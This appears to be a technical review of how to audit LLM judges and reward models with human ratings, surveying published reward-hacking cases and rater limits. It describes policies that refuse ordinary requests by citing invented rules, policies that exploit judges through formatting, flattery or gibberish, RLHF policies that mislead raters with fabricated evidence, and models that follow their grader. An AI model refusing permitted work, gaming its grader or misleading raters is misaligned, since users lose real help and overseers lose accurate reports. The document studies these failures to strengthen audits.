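Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for human ratings. Suppose the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the policy's outputs that people accept. Then even unlimited verdicts from the judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed. For example, if people accept 90% of a policy's answers and the judge agrees with people on 90%, then 200 human ratings combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 400 human ratings alone.

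The judge's usefulness depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. High agreement isn't enough, because a judge that accepted everything would also agree with people on 90% of these answers. The judge can multiply the value of the ratings by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), and under the theorem's conditions ρ² cannot exceed one half.

The proof applies when verdicts are yes-or-no, the rated outputs are a simple random sample, and the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts. For graded scores, the researchers prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except in a few cases where strong judges graded much weaker models. Stratified sampling might do somewhat better, but in their tests it rarely did.

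The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the factor can reach four. The judge of factual answers, which was shown the correct answers, made 5 errors per 100 answers after training, while the policy made 36. By the formula with ρ, its verdicts could make 100 ratings as informative as about 500 ratings alone. A judge of essays or medical advice without reference answers is unlikely to have such an advantage over a strong policy.

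The judge's scores also do less to reduce the number of human ratings needed as an exploit spreads, because the exploit weakens the correlation between those scores and people's ratings. The reduction applies only to estimating an average, so raters who read 100 outputs still have only 100 chances to notice an unknown exploit, however many other outputs the judge has scored.

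## Exploits that people found by reading trained outputs

In three published cases, policies earned very high scores, but people who read a few of the outputs could see that something had gone wrong.

### Summaries over-optimized against a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to write summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors to choose the better of two summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices. During training, the policy's reward for a summary was

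reward = reward model's score − β log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the policy gives to the summary and p₀ is the probability that the starting policy gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so β sets how much the policy loses by moving away from its starting point. The researchers varied β to produce policies optimized to different degrees against the same reward model. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the posts' own authors.

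Light optimization made people like the policy's summaries more. With further optimization their preference fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. OpenAI reports that when preference peaked, the summaries' predicted reward was about equal to the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a model in place of people.

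The paper prints eight summaries from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250. The final policies, trained against improved reward models, stopped at 14 and 18. Each of the eight summaries contains three question marks in the middle of a sentence, the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought-wise", an insult, and a closing plea that includes "pls". In one, a man who had asked whether 28 was too old to start gymnastics "stubbornly postponees" it. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, but reading two or three is enough to see that the policy had exploited its reward model.

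The reward model had little basis for scoring such text. According to the paper, only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons in its training data included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had reached a KL divergence of just 1.8. For the next reward model, the researchers added about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from policies trained against the earlier one.

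In a separate test of where the pleas came from, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. A reward model of the same size scored the version with the pointless question higher in 66% of pairs, while a larger one did so in only 25%. Most posts in the training data came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to reward any request for help.

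In most batches, the researchers also had contractors compare summaries from the starting policy with human-written ones, a precaution that other audits could copy. A change in the result over time would have shown that the raters' standards were shifting, but the result stayed roughly constant.

Agreement rates from the same project are harder to interpret than the ratings. The final large reward model agreed with raters on 70% of pairs of summaries written by a policy trained without reinforcement learning, and on 62% of pairs written by a policy trained with it. The raters' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%, although the second figure is uncertain by about six points. The reward model's agreement probably fell because the second policy's summaries were harder to tell apart, not because the policy had started to exploit the model.

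### Refusals that model judges scored highly

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large language model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge in place of people. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others had also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

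Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each prompt.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better. The reference judge's scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A developer who relied on the reference judge would have called these runs a success.

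Static agreement with the reference judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 fixed examples, did not predict any of this:

| Judge used in training | Alpha | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
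| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 0.860 | Failed to reach a high level |

All five judges have an alpha above the customary minimum of 0.8. Policies trained with the highest-alpha judge lost quality, and the last two judges had almost the same alpha but very different results.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of the apparent successes, a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all 100, the policy refused an ordinary request, such as one for a short essay, by citing a rule it had made up, and then praised its own refusal. The reference judge accepted the invented rule and gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions told it to treat answers designed to win a high score as very poor. The researchers tried several changes to the instructions, including some aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still failed to detect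 it.

If those 100 outputs were a random sample, the rule of three implies that at least 97% of the policy's outputs followed the pattern. A single output would have been enough to alert a reader, since someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal can see that the answer is useless.

The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On 250 creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 and slightly behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On 500 harder prompts, which include programming and maths problems, it scored 39.1%.

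A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Its outputs included extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage. So adding GPT-4.1 to a panel of judges might not have exposed either policy.

This result makes other studies that use a large model in place of human raters less convincing. When the large model's score falls, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, something has probably gone wrong. But a rise may only mean that the policy has found an exploit that works on both the large model and the judge it was trained against.

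### Formatting that passed for correct answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an exploit found by accident in a comparison of four reward mixtures on four base models. In 12 of the 16 runs, GPT-4o provided some or all of the reward by comparing the policy's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with the correct answers. GPT-4o also graded answers to 150 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that was not used in training.

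Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The other trained the small model Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA. In that run, the judge accepted near 5% of the model's SimpleQA answers for about 400 steps, and then the share climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Su noticed the jump in the training charts and suspected an exploit, because real learning would probably have been more gradual.

To check, Su had a program search each answer for the correct answer or its main words. The percentages in the post correspond to these counts:

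| Out of 150 SimpleQA answers | Before training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 8 | 47 |
| Containing the correct answer | 12 | 10 |
| Accepted without containing it | 1 | 40 |

The policy had become no better at answering the questions. Measured against the program's search, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 0.7% to 29%. The search is a rough test, because a correct answer can use different words and a wrong one can mention the right name in passing. But such cases could hardly account for 40 answers.

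The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as the share of accepted answers that contained the correct one, but its table shows that this is the share of all answers. Among accepted answers, it was about 15%. The judge also accepted only 31% of answers in the final count, compared with 95% on the chart, and Su doesn't explain the difference.

Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, and it accepted between 32% and 34% each time, so noise in the judge was not the cause. The form of the answers had changed, as the policy had learned to write longer ones with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had made-up context sections, compared with at most 13%.

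Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers, without changing their content, to test whether formatting alone could raise the judge's acceptance rate. The rate for the original Qwen3-4B model rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The rate for the policy that had learned the exploit fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA. Su concludes that this policy's style was already close to the style the judge accepted most often.

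The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because the same reformatting raised the policy's acceptance rate on SimpleQA by ten points. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the rate fell slightly on both tests. A model that knows more than the policy might also correct some wrong answers while reformatting them, so some of the increase could reflect answers that became correct. Su doesn't report how many contained the correct answer afterwards. The comparison with the correct answers is stronger evidence of the exploit than the reformatting test.

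The case resembles the audit by Yang and colleagues, in which a judge that was also given the correct answers accepted no wrong answers in 200 outputs. Their policies answered with a single name or phrase, which left no room for headings or context sections. This restriction may have protected the judge as much as access to the correct answers did.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a short prompt to check only whether the policy's answer means the same as the correct one. Many later runs showed no hacking. But the old judge had been exploited in only one of the 12 runs that used it, so it would take 35 runs without hacking to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The post doesn't give the number of later runs.

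### Why a few readings were enough

These exploits worked on almost any prompt. A plea for help can follow any summary, a policy can refuse any request, and any answer can have headings. Training therefore rewarded the same trick across all the prompts, until most or nearly all outputs contained it. At the end of Su's run, 40 of the 47 accepted answers lacked the correct answer, so two accepted answers picked at random would have included at least one of those 40 about 98% of the time. Ten answers picked at random from all 150 would have included at least one about 95% of the time.

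Readers needed different information to spot each exploit. The over-optimized summaries look wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the posts, and the refusals look wrong to anyone who has seen the request. Su's policy wrote tidy, confident answers, and a reader without the correct answers might have rated them as highly as GPT-4o did.

Stiennon and colleagues found their exploit after deliberately over-optimizing their policies, Liu and colleagues by looking more closely at policies that had done surprisingly well, and Su by following up an odd chart. None of the three discoveries came from a routine audit of randomly chosen outputs. In the last two cases, the score rose slowly or not at all for hundreds of steps before it rose sharply. A sudden rise doesn't prove that there is an exploit, but reading ten outputs from just before it and ten from just after takes a few minutes and could have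 exposed both of these exploits.

### Exploits that fill only part of the outputs

An exploit can also remain partial, because it works only on certain prompts or because training stops before it has spread. Reading a few outputs is then much less reliable, especially if the pattern also occurs in honest answers. For example, one answer with headings is no evidence of hacking, so a reader has to notice that headings have become more common. Detecting a rise from 22% to 59% with 80% probability takes about 27 outputs from each stage, and detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 from each.

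Someone who reads rejected answers as well as accepted ones could notice a strange pattern before the judge often accepts it by mistake. The strings that Lyu and colleagues planted appeared in about 4% of answers, and the researchers required one judge to accept at least one of them about 10% of the time. A random sample of 100 answers would contain such a string 98% of the time, but a wrongly accepted one only about a third of the time.

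OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often with successive releases, mostly in one optional style. Responses in this "Nerdy" style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses. A random sample of 100 responses would include two or three in the Nerdy style on average, and about 8% of such samples would include none. A reader who did see a goblin in a playful answer would have had little reason to object.

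OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style consistently gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This comparison would work for any feature a developer can name, and it suits partial exploits well because the feature doesn't have to be common. It shows only that the reward and the feature are correlated, so people still have to decide whether the feature makes the answers worse.

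Some partial exploits change the tone of many answers without repeating a phrase that can be counted. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after training that included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model excessively flattering. Benchmarks had looked good and users in a trial had preferred the new version, but expert testers had reported that it "felt off". OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have measured the problem they noticed.

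The summarization project also had a mild distortion that was hard to see in any one output. The final policies wrote longer summaries than people did, and the raters tended to prefer longer ones. People chose the larger policy's summaries over the human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% after a statistical correction for length, so length did not explain most of the improvement. The reward model favoured length more strongly than people did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 63% of the time.

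Published cases are a poor guide to how many exploits are partial. Researchers are more likely to write about a policy that refuses every request than about one whose answers have become slightly too long, and they can't report exploits they didn't notice. Two of the three teams also continued training much further than a cautious developer might. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately went far past the peak, and Liu and colleagues trained for 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. Stopping earlier would have left subtler exploits, or none.

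Su's test suggests how large an unnoticed exploit could be. Adding structure to answers from policies that had not learned the trick raised their acceptance rates by 7 to 13 points, although some of that gain may have come from corrected answers. If another policy had slowly gained ten points by adding headings, the gain would have looked like ordinary progress on a chart.

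## When the raters miss the exploit or share the bias

A human audit can find only the errors that people notice. Readers noticed all three exploits described above, although noticing the last one required searching for the correct answers. Other exploits may work on the raters as well as on the judge, because people like the same superficial features or because they lack the time, knowledge or sources to check an answer.

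An exploit that also fools the raters makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge accepts 20 wrong answers in a sample of 100, and raters accept 16 of those 20. The developer counts only 4 false acceptances. The other 16 go into the "both accept" group, where they raise agreement and look like confirmed improvement.

### Biases that people and judges share

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far people and automated judges share a preference for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write pairs of answers to 100 questions, where the two answers in a pair differed mainly in that feature. Three people chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three prompted judges.

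The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, but the rate varied widely by feature. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, and on only about 15% of those that tested list formatting. Raters would therefore probably object to a policy that had learned to be vague, but they might score a policy that had learned to turn everything into lists as highly as the judge did.

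A reward model learns from human choices, so we should expect it to share some human tastes. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, people chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. This preference isn't always a mistake, because lists can make an answer easier to read, but it becomes a problem when the format hides a worse answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. Su's policy had learned a similar combination, using headings and made-up context sections.

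Human raters may catch a judge's bias toward flattery when the flattery is aimed at someone else, but people seem to respond differently when an assistant agrees with them personally. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters read praise of someone else's question and chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while prompted judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best,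 but no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

User ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving one language model different instructions, then tested them on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. An assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time. One without special instructions scored 59.6%, and one told to put agreeing with the user above almost everything else scored 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the assistants or asked it for feedback on their emails. They found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the assistant that scored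 59.6% and the one that scored 8.7%.

These people were discussing opinions and emails, so many of them may never have seen the agreeable assistant abandon a correct answer. The result is therefore limited evidence about raters who are checking facts, but it is still a good reason not to use users' satisfaction ratings of their own conversations as the human part of an audit. Having people rate conversations they took no part in would probably reduce the effect of flattery, though a rater who shares the user's opinion may still like to see it confirmed.

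### Confident answers with factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors affect people's ratings. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, and a different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less, so a developer who asks raters only about overall quality may barely notice these errors.

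In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 themselves. This is the share of answers in which each group found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
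|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found less than a third as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the uncertain ones, but by the researchers' count the authoritative answers had about twice as many. If a policy had learned to sound more authoritative, auditors relying on these crowdworkers could have concluded that it had become more accurate.

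The percentages in the researchers' column are based on few answers. They fit about 14 errors in 57 authoritative answers and 6 in 48 uncertain ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance, and even with no instruction about style, crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers.

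Lack of time was probably part of the reason. Crowdworkers had to check each pair of answers for several kinds of error, and the instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair and typically over £13 an hour, which suggests that most spent less than three minutes on each pair.

If raters notice only a fifth of the errors, the upper limit from 100 clean outputs rises from 3% to 15%. It would be about 33% for answers as persuasive as the authoritative ones, where the crowdworkers reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found.

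It is less clear whether training pushes policies towards this style. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so a reward model fitted to such scores could easily learn to reward it. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. But these models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

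### Whether training can teach a policy to mislead people

The best-known direct test is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model. The researchers used tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters as well as the policy.

In one task, the policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the raters judged the policy's answers to 250 questions,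 from both before and after training, without knowing which were which.

The passage task had two versions. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences between chatbots. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people also relied on a few simple tests.

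| Task and reward | Rise in answers raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

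The answers were barely more correct after training than before, so an audit with these raters would have confirmed a gain of 6 to 14 points that was almost entirely unreal. In the first row, raters choosing between two options ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The raters used the full three minutes on passages in both stages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had invented. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote.

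Researchers who had planned to build on this study later found serious problems in its code. Neither reward model for the passage task received the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. During training, the policy received only the opening of each passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to answer almost nine in ten of the questions. A policy trained this way can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. The study's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

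The critics reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original policy's had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference.

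The original team replied that they had limited the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short and that they had never rewarded the policy for deceiving people. The critics answered that the paper mentioned neither restriction and described its training as standard. The critics have the better case on this point, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the policy read the question's source.

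The human ratings are still valid despite this criticism. The critics used no human raters, and a flaw in the training code does not change the fact that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies. The study still shows that human approval can rise without any improvement in the answers. It is no longer good evidence that ordinary training has this effect, and the effects it measured are probably larger than a sound training setup would produce. The critics did not rerun the programming task or the other version of the passage task, so the size of the effects on those tasks is still unknown.

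*Machine Bullshit* (2025) points to the same risk but doesn't establish how common it is. In that study, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured also became much more frequent.

The bugs make the study more useful to an auditor in one respect, because any developer could accidentally cut off a policy's inputs, and here the human ratings rose anyway.

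### When human signals conflict

People can also disagree about whether a model has improved. Users in a trial liked the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, while some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company weighed their reactions.

In small user trials, OpenAI records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. Experts inside the company also talk with each new model at length. Some of them worried about this update's changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user results, began withdrawing it three days later, and has said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

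The trial was a weak check because it partly repeated the training signal, which also included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A policy trained to earn users' approval will probably earn it in a trial with similar users, even if its answers are no better. An audit is more informative if its raters did not supply the judge's training data and are asked a different question from the one whose answers the judge learned to predict.

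One correct warning from OpenAI's expert testers is weak evidence that their unease was reliable enough to act on alone, because the account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A vague doubt is more useful as a reason to design a specific test. For instance, raters could have checked how often the old and new versions endorsed a false claim or praised a bad plan. OpenAI has since added evaluations for sycophancy, and says it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

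### Good outputs from a model that follows its grader

Even a rater who makes no mistakes can judge only the sampled outputs. Those outputs may be good because the model has learned to do what it predicts its grader will reward, in which case it may behave differently when that prediction changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader over the company that develops it. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. According to one set, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two. If each copy tends to write code in the way it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the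 grader.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this test to four checkpoints from early to late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew over training, while its tendency to side with other authorities changed much less. Its honesty also came to depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded. This belief had a far larger effect on whether the late checkpoint would break a promise to its supervisor to finish a task than on whether the early checkpoint would.

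An audit could therefore collect honest answers, grade them all correctly, and still poorly predict what the model does when it believes that only finishing the task counts. The experiments do not show a model deceiving a human audit. The beliefs were artificial, and a released model would have gone through safety training. But better raters would not solve this problem. Sampling some outputs from ordinary use would help if the model behaves differently there. Telling the model in the prompt that nobody is grading it is less reliable because, as Højmark and colleagues note, models can be suspicious of such claims.

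### Better raters and better tools

Hiring experts solves this problem if their expertise is real and relevant. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes cases where one crowdworker read a reply as dismissive and another thought it showed understanding. Experts judging the same conversations never disagreed in this way.

Raters' own descriptions of their expertise are a less useful guide to their accuracy than a short test on outputs with known errors. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English got 68.5% right, and those who did not got 69.0%. Students recruited locally got 80.8%. Skilled raters can still be misled, as were the experienced readers and programmers chosen by Wen and colleagues.

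More time should help, but direct evidence is lacking. The passages in that study averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, but raters had only three minutes. People can do the task, since readers without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. But the researchers did not vary the limit, so their data don't show how many of the extra errors would disappear if raters had ten or thirty minutes.

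The evidence about giving raters sources is better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages.

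When raters saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations, they did better where it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This suggests that an audit should treat an assistant like the judge, showing raters its evidence but hiding its opinion. An assistant built on the same model as the judge may also overlook the same errors.

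The benefit of assistance did not last into a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters the full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice improved accuracy more than any form of assistance did, so a developer who audits regularly has a good reason to keep the same raters.

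Another way to help raters is to show them arguments for both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a language model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The single-model condition resembles an ordinary audit, in which the rater reads the policy's argument for its own answer but no argument against it.

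The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because 57.6% is not far above what guessing would achieve. The experiment also aimed for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting point. Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, with one analysis arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, but their raters did no better than without help. Carro and colleagues mention earlier work in which models trained to debate learned to exploit a weaker model acting as judge, so a debate could itself become a target for reward hacking.

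Asking raters about specific errors is cheaper and directs their attention to those errors, but it doesn't ensure that they can recognize them. When Hosking and colleagues had raters look for particular errors before giving an overall score, that score followed the errors more closely. Yet the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors had been asked about them directly. Their general impressions also affected their replies. When they saw an answer that belonged to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

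Raters can be wrong even when they point to a specific fault. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 faults that human annotators had marked in texts and judged only 45.3% of them correct, so an audit should not assume the automated judge erred whenever a rater marks a fault.

Combining ratings by majority vote helps when each rater is usually right. In the fact-checking study, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But it discards errors that only a minority of raters notice. If each of three raters independently notices 30% of the factual errors, a majority vote will catch only 22% of them, although at least one rater will notice 66%. Hosking and colleagues used the crowdworkers' most common verdict, which may partly explain why the reported error rates were so low. To find exploits, it is better to follow up everything that even one rater flags.

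A developer can measure what raters miss by mixing in outputs with known errors. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the exploit the developer is worried about. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers correctly gave a lower score more than 97% of the time to an answer that belonged to another prompt, but they missed most of the factual errors.

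## Checks that do not depend on human raters

Some exploits fool raters as well as the judge, and even careful raters can read only a small share of what a policy writes. Developers can catch some of what raters miss by comparing the judge's verdicts with known answers, having other models grade the same outputs, searching the training records for new habits, or trying tricks on the judge directly. These checks are cheap enough to repeat at many checkpoints, but each makes its own errors.

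### Known answers that the judge never sees

If a developer has the correct answers to some prompts and withholds them from the judge, a program can measure how often the judge is fooled. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tracks the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct. If q is the share of correct answers, the formulas given earlier make this

gap = (1 − q)FA − q × FR

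The gap can't exceed 1 − q, the fraction of answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers the judge can wrongly accept. A policy that is usually right can therefore gain little by exploiting its judge.

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B answered school-level maths problems and judged its own answers without a reference. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. These are the results on 1,319 test problems:

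| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 72% | 94% |
| Correct | 21% | 20% |
| Gap | 51 points | 74 points |
| False acceptance rate | 65% | 91% |

The paper emphasizes a gap of 74 points, but 51 of those points were there before training. The false acceptance rate shows that training added the other 23 by making wrong answers more convincing. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward caused the increase in the gap, not the training method.

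A check like this has far more statistical power than a human audit. About 1,050 of the test answers were wrong, more than twice the roughly 430 needed to detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from 5% to 10%. A program can grade them all in seconds.

The experiment created favourable conditions for hacking, which is its main limitation. When the model could reason before answering, it solved 84% of a related set of problems before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The result also varied between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in only three of five runs.

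The study also improved the judge without giving it the correct answers, by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, compared with 72% when the judge was told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same instruction made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

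Known answers are also useful when the judge already has them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on maths problems with a two-part judge. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program had rejected. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning the small model raised the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%.

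After about 450 training steps against the fine-tuned version of the judge, the reward suddenly rose. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its scores did not rise with the reward and fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. Policies trained with the version without fine-tuning did not exploit it, and the best of them reached a test accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 55.6% for the best policy trained with the fine-tuned version.

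GPT-4o was given the correct answers, but it is also a model and could have been exploited. Two people checked its verdicts on 1,000 answers and agreed with it almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). However, those answers came from fixed datasets rather than from a policy that had learned to write "{".

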